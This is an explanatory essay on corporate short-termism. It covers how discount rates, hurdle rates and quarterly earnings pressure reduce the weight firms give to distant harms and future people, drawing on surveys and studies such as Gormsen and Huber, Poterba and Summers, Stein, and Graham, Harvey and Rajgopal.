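# Corporate short-termism, discount rates and the weight firms give to future people

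## How a firm puts a present value on the future

Corporate short-termism is the habit of giving up larger long-run value for smaller near-term results. Critics of listed companies have long complained that managers cut research, drop sound projects and spend cash on share buybacks because the stock market puts too much weight on the next few months. A wider worry concerns people who do not yet exist, because some of the choices companies make today will have their worst effects in thirty or a hundred years. If managers convert every future gain and loss into its present value before comparing them, those people may count for very little.

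Whether they do depends in the first place on some arithmetic. It is not difficult, but it gives startling results over long periods.

### Compounding and present value

A deposit of $100 in an account that pays 4% a year grows to $104 after one year. If the interest stays in the account, it compounds: the first year's $4 also earns interest in the second year, which brings the balance to $108.16. After thirty years the account holds about $324.

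Present value is the same calculation run backwards. If $100 today grows into $324 in thirty years, then $324 in thirty years is worth $100 today, at least to someone who can earn 4%. In general

present value = future sum ÷ (1 + r)^n

where n is the number of years and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a later amount is marked down against an earlier one.

Now take a harm. A company learns that one of its sites will leak in thirty years and that the clean-up will cost it $10 billion. Suppose for simplicity that the leak is certain and that the company will pay the whole bill. At a discount rate of 4%, the present value of the harm is about $3.1 billion. That is the sum which, if the company invested it today at 4%, would grow to $10 billion just as the bill arrived. So a company that reasons this way will spend up to $3.1 billion today on preventing the leak, and no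 more. If prevention cost $4 billion, it would do better to invest the $4 billion, pay for the clean-up in thirty years and keep what was left over. (Nothing in the arithmetic obliges anyone actually to set the money aside.)

The same harm has a present value of $890 million at a discount rate of 8.4% and $126 million at 15.7%, the latter a little over 1% of its undiscounted value.

The lowest of these rates is close to what the US government pays to borrow for thirty years. The other two come from *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), which uses transcripts of listed companies' calls with investors to record the rates that managers stated. On average, managers put their firm's cost of capital at 8.4% and required a return of 15.7% to approve a project.

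### The cost of capital and the hurdle rate

A company might discount at 8.4% when a safe bond pays about 4% because the people who supply its money want more than that. Lenders want interest, and shareholders want a higher return still because they get paid only after the lenders and sometimes not at all. The cost of capital is the average of the two returns, weighted by how much of the firm's money comes from each group.

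Suppose a firm raises 30% of its money from lenders at 5% interest and 70% from shareholders who require a 10% return. Interest payments reduce the firm's tax bill, so at a tax rate of 20% the loans cost it 4% after tax. Its cost of capital is then 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 10%, or 8.2%.

Shareholders could always sell their shares and invest in another business of similar risk, so a project makes them poorer if it earns less than they would get there and richer if it earns more. Textbooks therefore advise a firm to add up the present values of everything a project will bring in, subtract the present values of everything it will cost, and go ahead if the result, the project's net present value, is positive. Many firms apply the same test by working out the yearly return at which the project would exactly break even and checking whether it exceeds a minimum, called the hurdle rate.

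Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, surveyed finance chiefs, mainly in the United States, and found that 77% of firms with revenues above $1 billion always or almost always use net present value when choosing projects, compared with 40% of smaller firms.

In the textbook view, the hurdle rate should equal the cost of capital if a new project is about as risky as the rest of the business. In practice it is usually higher. In early 2014, managers at the software company Intuit told investors that its cost of capital was 9 or 9.5% and its hurdle rate was 15%. A project might cost $100 million and return $112 million a year later. At 9.25%, that return is worth $102.5 million today, so the project makes Intuit's owners $2.5 million richer. At 15%, it is worth $97.4 million, less than the project costs, so the project misses the hurdle. The gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital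 is called the discount-rate wedge.

The 15.7% figure should be read with caution, because many firms leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and set a higher hurdle to make up for it. In the 15% of cases where Gormsen and Huber could be sure that managers had counted all such costs, the average hurdle was 11.5%. That is still well above 8.4%, but compared with 15.7% it roughly triples the weight of something thirty years away, as the table shows.

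| Discount rate | Where it comes from | $10bn harm in 10 years | in 30 years | in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Close to the US government's 30-year borrowing rate | $6.8bn | $3.1bn | $198m |
| 8.4% | Average cost of capital, as managers see it | $4.5bn | $0.89bn | $3.1m |
| 11.5% | Average hurdle rate, all overhead counted | $3.4bn | $382m | $187,000 |
| 15.7% | Average hurdle rate, all firms | $2.3bn | $126m | $4,600 |

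The highest rate is about four times the lowest, but the present values in the last column, which covers a century, differ by a factor of more than 40,000 because discounting compounds every year. Over ten years they differ by a factor of three. People who disagree by a few percentage points about the right rate can therefore agree on almost everything in next year's budget while disagreeing completely about the next century.

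### Real and nominal money

The $10 billion in the example is nominal, meaning it counts the dollars that will change hands in thirty years, when each dollar will buy less. Real, or constant-dollar, sums are adjusted for inflation and stated in today's prices. Interest rates can also be nominal or real.

The US government publishes both. In the memo that sets its discount rates for this year, Vought (2026), in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, put the thirty-year Treasury rate at 4.1% nominal and 2.0% real. He told agencies to use nominal rates for nominal sums and real rates for constant-dollar sums. (These rates are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building. Agencies may not use them to weigh regulations, so nobody should mistake them for a social discount rate, the rate for comparing costs and benefits to society at different dates.)

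Discounting real cash flows at a real rate gives the same present value as discounting nominal cash flows at a nominal rate, provided both use the same inflation assumption. A real rate of 2.0% and a nominal rate of 4.1% imply inflation of a little over 2% a year. At that inflation, $10 billion in thirty years will buy what $5.4 billion buys now. Discounting the $5.4 billion at 2.0% or the $10 billion at 4.1% gives a present value of $3.0 billion.

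Discounting a real amount at a nominal rate understates future harm whenever prices are rising. Suppose an engineer reports that the clean-up would cost $10 billion at today's prices, and someone in the finance department discounts that figure at the nominal 4.1%. The result is $3.0 billion instead of the correct $5.5 billion, which leaves out nearly half of the harm. This mistake is easy to make where lives are at stake, since analysts normally state the value of a life at today's prices. The corporate rates in the table are nominal, so they apply to harms stated in nominal terms.

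### Four reasons for neglecting the future

In the example of the leaking site, suppose the company could prevent the leak by spending $500 million today. Prevention is then an investment like any other, and saving $10 billion in thirty years would be a return of about 10.5% a year. If the company declines, short-termism is only one possible explanation, though it is the one critics will give.

The company may have a high discount rate for good reason. If its business is risky and its investors require a 12% return, the harm has a present value of $334 million, and spending $500 million to avoid it would make the owners poorer. The managers have taken year thirty into account, and although one may dislike the low value they gave it, they have made no mistake by the company's own standards.

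A firm may also have a short planning horizon. If its forecasts stop at year five or year ten, a leak after that never enters the spreadsheet, and the decision would be the same even with a discount rate of zero. Finance chiefs told Graham that they regard their plans as reliable only two years ahead. Many firms, especially small ones, rely on the payback rule, which asks how many years a project needs to return what it cost. As firms commonly apply it, the rule ignores the time value of money, so a dollar in year three counts as much as a dollar today, but a dollar that arrives after the cut-off counts for nothing. Companies still make long investments, as Graham points out, but they base them on forecasts that they trust less the further out they go.

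Short-termism, strictly defined, is a mistake even when judged only by the firm's own interests. Suppose the company's cost of capital is 8.4% and its managers know about the leak. Preventing it is worth $890 million to the owners and costs $500 million, but the managers decide against it because the expense would reduce this year's earnings. Their decision costs shareholders $390 million. *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (Roe 2022) proposes essentially this test, under which a decision is short-termist only if its long-run cost to the company itself, properly discounted, exceeds its short-run gain. Managers who used a hurdle rate of 15.7% would also refuse to prevent the leak, even if they weren't worried about earnings. Whether that is also a mistake depends on why they set the rate so high.

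Finally, the harm may be an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. If the leak will poison a town downstream that will never be able to make the company pay, the company gives the harm no weight whether its discount rate is 15.7%, 4% or zero, so a lower rate does not protect the town. Roe's example is the chemical company DuPont, which discharged a toxic chemical from its Teflon production for six decades. Its managers knew of the danger and refused inexpensive measures to reduce it. Judges and commentators had praised DuPont as a model of long-term management, and a shareholder who held the stock for all sixty years came out ahead.

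Roe also shows how easily an externality can pass for short-termism. Suppose a thousand firms each gain $1 million from a harmful shortcut, and one of them gets caught and pays $50 million. Each firm faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 million, an expected loss of $50,000, against a sure gain of twenty times as much. The shortcut was an excellent bet for each firm, and the problem was that other people bore the harm. Newspapers will nonetheless report that the firm that got caught wrecked its future for a quick profit.

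The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Longer-dated pay or more patient shareholders might cure short-termism, but they would not have helped the people who drank DuPont's chemical. Roe argues that protecting such people requires liability, regulation or managers with a conscience.

### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in hand, one can state the worry about future people as an argument.

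1. Firms mark down distant outcomes steeply.
2. Marking down later money marks down later people.
3. Harms to future people reach a firm's decisions only as discounted costs that it expects to bear.
4. This follows from rules and incentives, so good intentions alone do not remove it.

If all four premises are true, even a well-meaning company, whether it builds aircraft or advanced AI systems, will give very little weight to people living decades from now. People often call such a problem "structural". Here the word refers only to premise 4 and does not imply that the problem is permanent or that nobody could change the rules.

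The premises need different kinds of support. Premise 1 is a claim about behaviour, so the evidence for and against it is the rates managers state, the projects they then approve or refuse, what they do when a quarterly report or pay date approaches, and how investors price distant profits. A high stated rate does not establish the premise by itself, since managers may skew the forecasts or waive the rate.

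Premise 2 is a question in ethics and the theory of discounting, so no survey could settle it. Greenfield and Partnoy (2025), in *The Externality of Discounted Externalities*, value the loss of a life at $10 million. At that value and a 7% discount rate, a death one hundred years from now has a present value of about $11,500. Does that figure rank the person, or only the money? Bakija's *Primer on Discounting* stresses that present value is basically about opportunity cost, the best return available elsewhere, and does not by itself settle how much to put aside for later. That reading suggests that only the money is at issue. But a person who discounts her own savings is trading one part of her life against another. When the costs fall on a later generation, we are discounting other people's consumption, as CORE Econ's *Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* points out. The two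 cases use the same formula, but it is not obvious that they have the same justification.

Premise 3 depends on the law and on what firms spend. The chance that a company will have to pay for a harm depends on who can sue, for how long, and whether the company will still exist when they do. That chance matters as much as the discount rate, because the discounted cost is multiplied by it. If there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will collect for the leak, the $10 billion becomes an expected cost of $1 billion, which at 8.4% is worth $89 million today. If companies spend money to prevent harms they would never have had to pay for, that would count against the premise.

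Premise 4 is the hardest to test, because it concerns what would happen if the people changed and the rules did not. One can compare companies whose leaders profess different aims under the same pressures, or look at what happens when a company changes its charter or its owners. Legal scholars already disagree. Greenfield and Partnoy hold that companies discount more heavily than governments do because of financial markets and the cost of capital, not bad faith. Roe lists the conscience of executives as one of the two things that stop a firm from pushing its costs onto others. Both could be right about different harms. A conscientious manager might refuse to poison a river this year but still apply an 8.4% discount rate when she budgets for a leak in year thirty.

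## What return firms demand of long projects

Premise 1 is that firms discount distant outcomes steeply. The most direct evidence for it is the hurdle rates that managers state, which are high and have stayed high as the cost of capital has fallen. There is only weak evidence that these rates reflect impatience, meaning that managers care less about money in year thirty than their own investors do. But most of the better explanations would count against a thirty-year project just as much.

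### What managers tell investors

Gormsen and Huber downloaded about 400,000 transcripts of companies' calls with investors from 2002 to 2021 and searched them for paragraphs that contained both a relevant term and a percentage. A team of research assistants read the resulting 74,000 paragraphs over two and a half years, with at least two people reading each. They recorded a rate only when a manager stated it as a required minimum, so a hope of earning 15% did not count. This produced 2,728 hurdle rates from 1,284 firms and about as many figures for managers' perceived cost of capital.

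Only about 1% of the calls contain a hurdle rate. Gormsen and Huber found no sign that managers bring up the subject when something is wrong, since firms were no more likely to state a rate when their risk of bankruptcy was high. The firms in the data are much larger than average but otherwise resemble other listed companies. Managers also have reason to be accurate, because analysts can check the figures against later results and lawyers use the calls as evidence in securities cases.

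Hurdle rates averaged 15.7%, against a perceived cost of capital of 8.4%, but they varied widely. One in twenty was 8% or lower, and one in twenty was 27.5% or higher. The average was also higher than the roughly 13.5% a year that US listed firms earned on their invested capital, although a firm's minimum required return should not exceed its average return. This discrepancy arises because many firms leave head-office costs out of their forecasts. Among firms that count all these costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%, which is below what firms earned and reduces the gap to be explained from about 7 points to about 3. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), a later summary of their research, also puts the average gap at 3 points.

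Firms' hurdle rates are high, but their weak response to changes in the cost of capital is more surprising. In the textbook view, a firm whose cost of capital falls by one percentage point should lower its hurdle rate by one point. Gormsen and Huber found no noticeable change within two years, a change of about a quarter of a point after three or four years, and about 0.6 of a point after twelve years or more. Managers do know that their cost of capital has changed. Within two years, about 70% of firms state a different figure for it, but only 17% state a different hurdle rate.

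The cost of capital fell steadily after 2002, and firms' hurdle rates did not keep up. The gap between the two, called the discount-rate wedge, therefore grew by about 2.5 percentage points at the average US firm between 2002 and 2021. The slow adjustment of hurdle rates accounts for over half of that growth. If the cost of capital had stayed at its 2021 level, the wedge would have taken up to twenty years to return to its 2002 size.

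Impatience explains this pattern poorly. Managers would have had to grow steadily more impatient for two decades, when all they visibly did was leave their hurdle rates unchanged. Hurdle rates are nominal, so if expected inflation rises and the hurdle rate stays the same, the real return the firm demands falls. Gormsen and Huber report that firms which seldom change their rates invest more at such times. Impatience would not predict this, since rising prices give managers no reason to mind waiting less.

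Firms' stated rates do bear on how much they invest. When a firm's wedge rises by one point, its net investment over the following year is lower by about 0.8% of its capital stock, so a firm that would have added 5% to its plant and equipment adds 4.2%. This is a correlation within firms over time, not an experimental result, but the estimate hardly changes when Gormsen and Huber allow for the firm's market value and cost of capital, and it is close to what a standard model predicts if managers use the rates they state. The estimate covers all investment together, so it can't be used to tell whether long projects are cut more than short ones.

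Gormsen and Huber also use the wedge to explain why US investment has not kept up with Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by the cost of replacing them. Economists use Q to gauge how attractive investment should be. Q has risen since 2002 without a matching rise in investment, and by 2019 the shortfall was roughly 20% of the US capital stock. Most of the shortfall disappeared once Gormsen and Huber recalculated Q with the wedge included. Their wedge for the 1990s is shaky, however, because their transcripts begin later. They estimated it from a 1990 survey and interpolated in a straight line from there to 2003.

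### Surveys before and since

In *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, Poterba and Summers (1995) surveyed the chief executives of the Fortune 1,000, a list of the largest US companies, when many Americans blamed short horizons for US industry's losses to Japan. They received 228 usable replies. The average hurdle rate, the minimum return a firm requires of a project, was 12.2% after inflation. Over the previous six decades or so, shares had returned about 7% a year after inflation and corporate bonds less than 2%. Poterba and Summers warned that executives who worried about short-sightedness may have been more likely to reply.

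Poterba and Summers's other results suggest that the hurdle rate is a poor gauge of patience. The American firms devoted on average 21% of their research budgets to projects with no expected payoff within five years, compared with 19% ten years earlier, and only 24% of the chief executives thought their firm's horizon had shortened over that decade. They also sent the questionnaire to large firms abroad. The European firms that answered had an average real hurdle rate of 12.9%, slightly higher than the American firms' rate, but spent a much larger share of their research money on long-term projects. Only 4% of the German firms and 16% of the British ones replied, so this proves little, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if high hurdle rates and short horizons went together.

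Later surveys have kept finding a gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital. In a Duke University survey reported by the trade magazine CFO (2017), 306 finance executives gave an average hurdle rate of 13.6% and an average cost of capital of 10.6%, again a gap of 3 points.

The newest figures seem to conflict with earlier ones. The Association for Financial Professionals, a trade body for corporate treasurers, surveyed 295 practitioners in October 2025. AFP (2026) reported that 62% of their organisations use their calculated cost of capital as the hurdle rate, while 38%, particularly smaller or privately held firms, set a higher one. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most organisations have no wedge between their hurdle rate and their cost of capital.

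I doubt that a firm's report of adding nothing to its cost of capital should be taken at face value, because the firm can build a safety margin into the calculation and still report this truthfully. *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues, 2016) matched finance chiefs' survey answers to data on the same firms. According to the CFA Institute's digest (2017), the 127 firms used an average discount rate of 15.1%, about twice the cost of capital the researchers calculated for them. Yet 74% of respondents said the rate they reported was their cost of capital.

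### Why firms add a margin

Gormsen and Huber found 123 calls on which a manager justified setting the hurdle rate above the cost of capital or refusing to lower it. In 59% of them, the reason given was that a high or stable rate creates value for shareholders. These explanations cannot settle on their own whether managers are impatient, because an impatient manager would be unlikely to admit it to investors. But there is a respectable argument that a high or stable rate does create value.

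Managers who like running a bigger company may spend spare cash on projects that enlarge the firm without enriching its owners, which economists call empire building. A high, fixed hurdle rate restrains them. In 2015 the finance chief of Ball, a packaging company, told analysts that it had kept its hurdle rate at 9% although its cost of capital was below 6%, reasoning that investors gain only from returns above that cost.

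Compared with discounting at 6%, Ball's hurdle rate takes about 8% off the value of a payoff in year three and 57% off one in year thirty. A project's length does not make it a vanity project, so restraining empire building is not a good reason to penalize long projects more heavily. But the sponsor of a thirty-year project will probably have retired before anyone can judge it, so owners may reasonably distrust such proposals more than others. A high hurdle rate is at least a crude way to express that distrust.

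A firm can keep its hurdle rate above its cost of capital only if it faces limited competition, because in a crowded market it will lose ground to rivals that accept the profitable projects it turns down. Gormsen and Huber found that firms with little market power lowered their hurdle rates as capital became cheaper, while firms with a lot of it did not. A firm one standard deviation above the average in market power in the early 2000s widened the wedge between its hurdle rate and its cost of capital by an extra 1.8 points over the next two decades. Market power explains which firms can maintain a wedge, but not why they want one. This is still bad for long projects, because a firm with a secure position ought to be the best placed to wait thirty years for its money.

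Jagannathan and colleagues favour another explanation, a shortage of managers' time. A firm with plenty of money but few capable people cannot take on every good project, so it requires a higher return and saves its people for better projects. Jagannathan and colleagues found that firms with high rates had little debt and large cash holdings, the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of cash explained the high rates. In Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?*, Jagannathan adds that firms which described themselves as organisationally constrained also had larger margins. A lack of cash probably matters in some cases too. The pipeline company Kinder Morgan told investors that it required 15% because it wanted to fund its projects and dividend from its own cash flow, and Gormsen and Huber, using a different index of financial constraints, found larger wedges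 among financially constrained firms. Some of the margin that Jagannathan and colleagues measured may also be overhead.

Even if managerial time is scarce, a high hurdle rate is a strange way to ration it. Two projects might each cost $100 million and occupy the same team for one year. One pays $118 million at the end of that year, and the other pays $1.5 billion in year thirty and needs no further attention. At a cost of capital of 8.4%, the quick project makes the owners about $9 million richer and the slow one about $33 million richer, so the slow one is a far better use of the team's time. But the quick project returns 18% a year and the slow one 9.4%, so a firm with a 15% hurdle rate will choose the quick one. Scarce managerial time would justify a penalty on long projects only if they kept managers busy for longer.

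Some firms raise the hurdle rate because the people who propose projects exaggerate future income. Poterba and Summers point out that this unintentionally favors shorter projects. In their example, a five-year project and a ten-year project are equally valuable, and their sponsors overstate each year's income by 10%. If head office raises the hurdle rate instead of cutting the forecasts, the five-year project will look better.

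To put numbers on their example, suppose that each project costs $100 million, pays the same amount every year, and would exactly break even at a cost of capital of 8.4% if the forecasts were honest. Raising the hurdle rate to about 12.1% cancels the exaggeration in the five-year project. At that rate, the exaggerated income of the ten-year project is worth only $94 million, and that of a thirty-year project about $81 million. All three sponsors exaggerated by the same proportion, but the higher rate penalizes only the two longer projects. This would be fair if forecasts became more inflated the further out they went, and they may well do so, since finance chiefs told Graham they trust their plans only two years ahead. But nobody seems to have chosen 3 points to match the way optimism grows. Gormsen and Huber do not rule out optimism but think that overhead is enough to explain the level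 of reported rates.

A high hurdle rate may also be a rough way to account for the value of waiting. Suppose a plant costs $100 million, and a court ruling due next year will make it worth either $150 million or $70 million, with equal chances. Building now brings an expected gain of $10 million. If the firm waits a year, it can build only if the ruling is good. It then has an even chance of gaining $50 million, which is worth about $23 million today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now has a positive net present value. Managers who demand a few extra points of return will often reach the same decision without calculating the value of waiting. Gormsen and Huber found some support for this explanation, since an increase in risk raised the wedge more at firms whose assets are hard to resell.

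The value of waiting for more information is an especially strong reason for high hurdle rates on long projects, which are often uncertain and hard to undo. But it only justifies delay. If a firm keeps the same hurdle rate after the uncertainty is resolved, it may still turn down a thirty-year plant. And if the opportunity lapses before then, the firm never had the option to wait.

Overhead accounts for the largest part of the reported gap. It is the least troubling of these explanations, but it can still do some harm. If a project needs head office's attention every year, an annual surcharge of about 4 points is a rough but reasonable way to cover the cost. If head office does all its work in the first year of a thirty-year project, the firm keeps charging for that work for another 29 years. Firms could avoid this by including the cost in the project's forecast, as textbooks recommend.

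### One rate for every project and every year

These explanations all lead to the same result because firms use the discount rate to deal with several problems. The rate compounds, so an extra percentage point added for any reason lowers the present value of a project's returns further for every year until they arrive.

Using a single rate makes this worse. *The WACC Fallacy* (Krüger, Landier and Thesmar, 2015) cites survey evidence that most firms value all their projects at one rate. (WACC is the weighted average cost of capital.) Because the right rate depends on a project's risk, such firms overvalue risky projects and undervalue safe ones. The table shows the effect of applying 11.5% to three projects, each with an expected payoff of $100 million. The rates in the second column are illustrative.

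| Project | Rate that suits its risk | Value at that rate | Value at 11.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain payoff in year 3 | 4% | $88.9m | $72.1m |
| Risky payoff in year 3 | 15% | $65.8m | $72.1m |
| Nearly certain payoff in year 30 | 4% | $30.8m | $3.8m |

Because the firm uses a single rate, it values the risky payoff and the nearly certain one in year three equally, with no deduction for risk. It values the late payoff at about 5% of the early one, when the right figure is about 35%. A payoff that was both late and very risky would be overvalued, because the firm would discount it at 11.5% instead of the appropriate 15%. But a late payoff of average risk loses much of its value whenever the firm's rate includes a wedge. Discounted at 11.5% instead of 8.4%, a payoff of average risk keeps 92% of its value if it arrives in year three and 43% if it arrives in year thirty.

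The same effect appears in Gormsen and Huber's model, where a manager's valuation of the firm's capital equals the market's valuation divided by 1 + (wedge × duration). Duration is roughly the average wait for the cash. With a wedge of 5 percentage points, a manager undervalues capital by a fifth if the average wait is five years and by half if it is twenty. Gormsen and Huber estimate that the typical listed firm has a duration of twenty years.

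Often the firm has a better way to deal with risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a project fails during construction, after which it is safe. The correct adjustment is to multiply the payoff by 0.8, whenever it comes. Raising the discount rate from 8.4% to 11.5% makes the same deduction for a payoff in year eight, but for one in year thirty it takes off 57%. It charges the firm for thirty years of construction risk. According to AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026), 63% of respondents manage uncertainty by evaluating pessimistic scenarios and 52% build cushions into their projections, neither of which need penalise lateness. But 48% raise the hurdle rate. (The answers overlap, so many firms evidently do both and may be counting the same risk twice.)

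Most of the firms that Poterba and Summers surveyed had more than one hurdle rate, and the gap between a firm's highest and lowest averaged 11.2 percentage points. The few executives who explained the difference suggested that strategic projects, such as entering a new market, got the lower rates. Gormsen and Huber report that since 2016 some of the largest energy companies have applied lower rates to their greener divisions, including renewable energy. So a thirty-year project may be approved if someone senior thinks it is important. This qualifies premise 1, because the average stated rate will then overstate the return a firm demands of the long projects it cares about most. Long projects that nobody has singled out do not benefit, and Gormsen and Huber note that few firms, if any, use different rates for cash that arrives in different years.

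### From profits to harms

All of these rates are returns that managers require on investments meant to make a profit. None of the surveys covered the rate a firm applies to a clean-up bill due in thirty years, or to an injury that someone else will suffer. The figures above don't show whether spending to prevent a harm competes for the same budget as a new factory and faces the same hurdle rate, though it may.

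Several of the reasons for a wedge would also make little sense for future harms. A manager who wants to line a waste pit is not trying to expand the business for personal gain, and the firm may have no option to wait if it can line the pit only before filling it. A higher discount rate helps correct the estimate when a sponsor exaggerates a project's future income, but it makes the error worse when someone understates a future harm, because it shrinks a figure that was already too small.

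The choice of a rate for such a liability is a problem of its own, separate from what firms demand of their investments.

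## Quarterly reporting and the timing of executive pay

Quarterly reporting puts pressure on managers of listed companies. Every three months a US company publishes its profits, the financial press compares them with analysts' forecasts, and the share price moves. Executives often hold shares that they will soon be free to sell, so the result affects their own wealth. Cutting worthwhile spending to improve the reported profit is short-termism in the strict sense, because the company's owners lose more later than they gain now.

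There is fairly good evidence that some managers favor short-term results over long-term value, but this does not show that changing the reporting calendar or delaying their pay would lead them to protect people living decades from now.

### Borrowing from next year

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) presents a model in which managers damage their company because they care about its share price, even though investors are never fooled. Many economists in the 1980s had rejected the common complaint that the stock market makes managers short-sighted. They argued that investors are not easily fooled, so a manager who damages the business to improve this year's profits will only lower the share price. Michael Jensen, who held this view, concluded that managers become short-sighted when they care too little about share prices.

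The model starts from a company's natural earnings, the profits it would report if managers did nothing to inflate them. Part of these earnings lasts, drifting up or down over the years, and the rest is luck that vanishes by the following year. Nobody, including the managers, can see the two parts separately, so when profits rise, investors assume some of the rise will last.

If α is that share and profits are $1 higher than expected, investors expect them to be α dollars higher in every later year. At a discount rate of r, this raises the value of the company by α ÷ r. If α is one half and r is 8.4%, the average cost of capital that managers state, an extra dollar of profit adds almost $6 to the value of the shares. Stein derives α from the formula √(k + k²/4) − k/2, where k is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the luck. α is therefore smaller when luck accounts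 for more of the variation in profits.

Managers can also raise this year's profits at the expense of next year's, which Stein calls borrowing. A company might take staff off client service, which saves wages now and loses customers later, or it might raise its prices and give up market share. Investors cannot spot such decisions, because the accounts show only lower operating costs or higher revenue. Borrowing b dollars this year costs c(b) dollars next year. The first dollar costs 1 + r, since managers begin with the spending that was barely worth its price, and each further dollar costs more. The company therefore reports

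reported earnings = natural earnings + b − c(last year's b)

and its long-run value is highest if managers never borrow.

The managers own shares. Each year the company pays out its earnings as a dividend, after which the managers sell a fraction π of their shares and keep the rest. (Stein also lets π stand for the chance that a takeover will force them to sell, or for the company's need to raise money by issuing shares.) If they borrow one more dollar, they gain that dollar plus π times the α ÷ r that it adds to the share price. A year later they bear the marginal cost of the borrowing, c′(b), on the shares they kept. They stop borrowing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

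c′(b) = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

If π is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + r and the managers do not borrow. If they will sell just 1% of their shares this year, with the same α and r as before, the right-hand side is about 1.16. They will then cut any hidden spending that would return less than 16% over the next year, although the owners would want any spending that returns more than 8.4%. If they plan to sell 5%, they will cut anything that returns less than 48%. The values of α and π are invented, so these figures are not estimates, but they show that a small interest in today's price can do a lot of damage, because each borrowed dollar moves the price by six dollars.

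Stein points out that one can read c′(b) as one plus a hurdle rate. His model therefore offers another explanation of the discount-rate wedge, at least for spending that investors cannot see.

Investors know what managers in this position do and allow for it, so the managers do not deceive them. Suppose natural earnings are $100 million a year. Each year the managers borrow $5 million from the next year's earnings and repay $5.6 million for the previous year's borrowing, so the company reports $99.4 million. Investors add back $0.6 million and arrive at the correct figure, but the company still loses $0.6 million a year.

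Suppose a new manager decides to stop borrowing. She must still pay $5.6 million for last year's borrowing, so she reports $94.4 million. Investors expect the usual borrowing, add back $0.6 million as before, and conclude that natural earnings have fallen to $95 million. If they expect half of the fall to last, they will value the company about $30 million lower. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers did not borrow and investors expected them not to, but if investors expected that, any manager could gain by borrowing a little.

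The model also undermines some popular evidence that managers are not short-sighted. Share prices tend to rise when a company announces a new investment, which Jensen took as a sign that managers have no reason to hold back. In Stein's model the price would rise by more if managers were short-sighted, because investors would know that such managers approve only excellent projects. The success of young companies that invest heavily and lose money also proves little about established ones. A start-up's current profits are almost no guide to its future, so α is close to zero and its managers have little to gain from inflating them.

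### What finance chiefs admit to

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of an association of finance executives, handed out paper copies at a conference in New York, and interviewed 20 finance chiefs at length. They received answers from 401 firms, a response rate of about 10%.

Shortly after the Enron fraud, Graham and colleagues asked executives what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. Only 8% said it would alter an accounting assumption, such as the expected cost of pensions. Executives had good reason at the time to avoid anything an auditor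 might question, and auditors do not review decisions to postpone repairs.

Another question described a project that would return 16% at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share, and taking the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average stated chance of taking it |
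|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row. The only change between the first row and the second is that the company now misses its forecast, and the average chance of going ahead falls by 21 points to 59%. That figure is the average of the probabilities respondents gave, although people, including Graham and colleagues, sometimes describe it as the share of managers who would accept the project. About a third of respondents put the chance below one half, and 10% put it at zero.

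In the first row, a company that would still meet its forecast takes the project only 80% of the time. Some respondents may want a safety margin, and others may have a hurdle rate above 16%, which would not be unusual. That reluctance is not evidence of quarterly pressure, and some of the reluctance in the other rows may have the same causes. The last row is harder to explain, because managers are least willing to invest when the company has already missed its forecast by 50 cents and has little left to protect. They may fear a larger miss as well as the miss itself.

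78% of the executives would give up some value in exchange for smoother earnings, though Graham and colleagues describe the sacrifices as small or moderate. Many executives thought these sacrifices sensible because, in their view, investors assume that any well-run company can find an extra cent or two, and conclude that a company that fails to do so must be hiding something worse. One finance chief compared a missed target to seeing one cockroach and concluding that there are hundreds behind the walls. This is very close to the inference that traps the honest manager in Stein's model.

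The executives' reasons for meeting targets also matter for how to remove the pressure. Meeting targets builds credibility with investors, according to 86% of them, while 82% agreed that it supports the share price and 77% that it helps managers' own reputations. Only 40% agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses. Executives may be more willing to admit worrying about the share price than about their own pay. But if they mainly fear for their careers, a longer pay schedule will remove only part of the pressure.

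### Firms that just meet their forecasts

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, looked in company accounts for what survey respondents said they would do. His main sample covers about 1,500 US listed firms between 1990 and 2018, which carry out roughly half of all US research and development (R&D). For each year he compared a firm's profit with the analysts' median forecast from the start of that year. If no firm were adjusting anything to meet the forecast, about as many should land just above it as just below it, but firms were about 1.8 times as likely to land just above.

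Terry found that R&D spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at firms that just met their forecast than at firms that just missed it. Selling, general and administrative spending, which includes advertising, grew 3.5 points more slowly. Spending on plant and equipment grew 2 points more slowly, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

US accounting rules explain the difference. A company must subtract all of its R&D spending from profit in the year it spends the money, but it spreads the cost of a machine over the machine's working life. Cancelling $10 million of research therefore adds $10 million to this year's profit before tax, while cancelling the purchase of a $10 million machine with a ten-year life adds about $1 million.

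Stein describes a case in which accounting treatment seems to have affected investment. The semiconductor company Analog Devices set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in small technology firms, and by the end of 1984 it had put more than $28 million into them. These firms' losses did not appear in Analog's own income statement. After a change in accounting standards in 1985, they did, and over the next three years they reduced Analog's profits by an average of 18%. New investment by the subsidiary fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research continued to grow. Investment may have fallen because the ventures ran out of good prospects, and Stein claims only that the case is suggestive.

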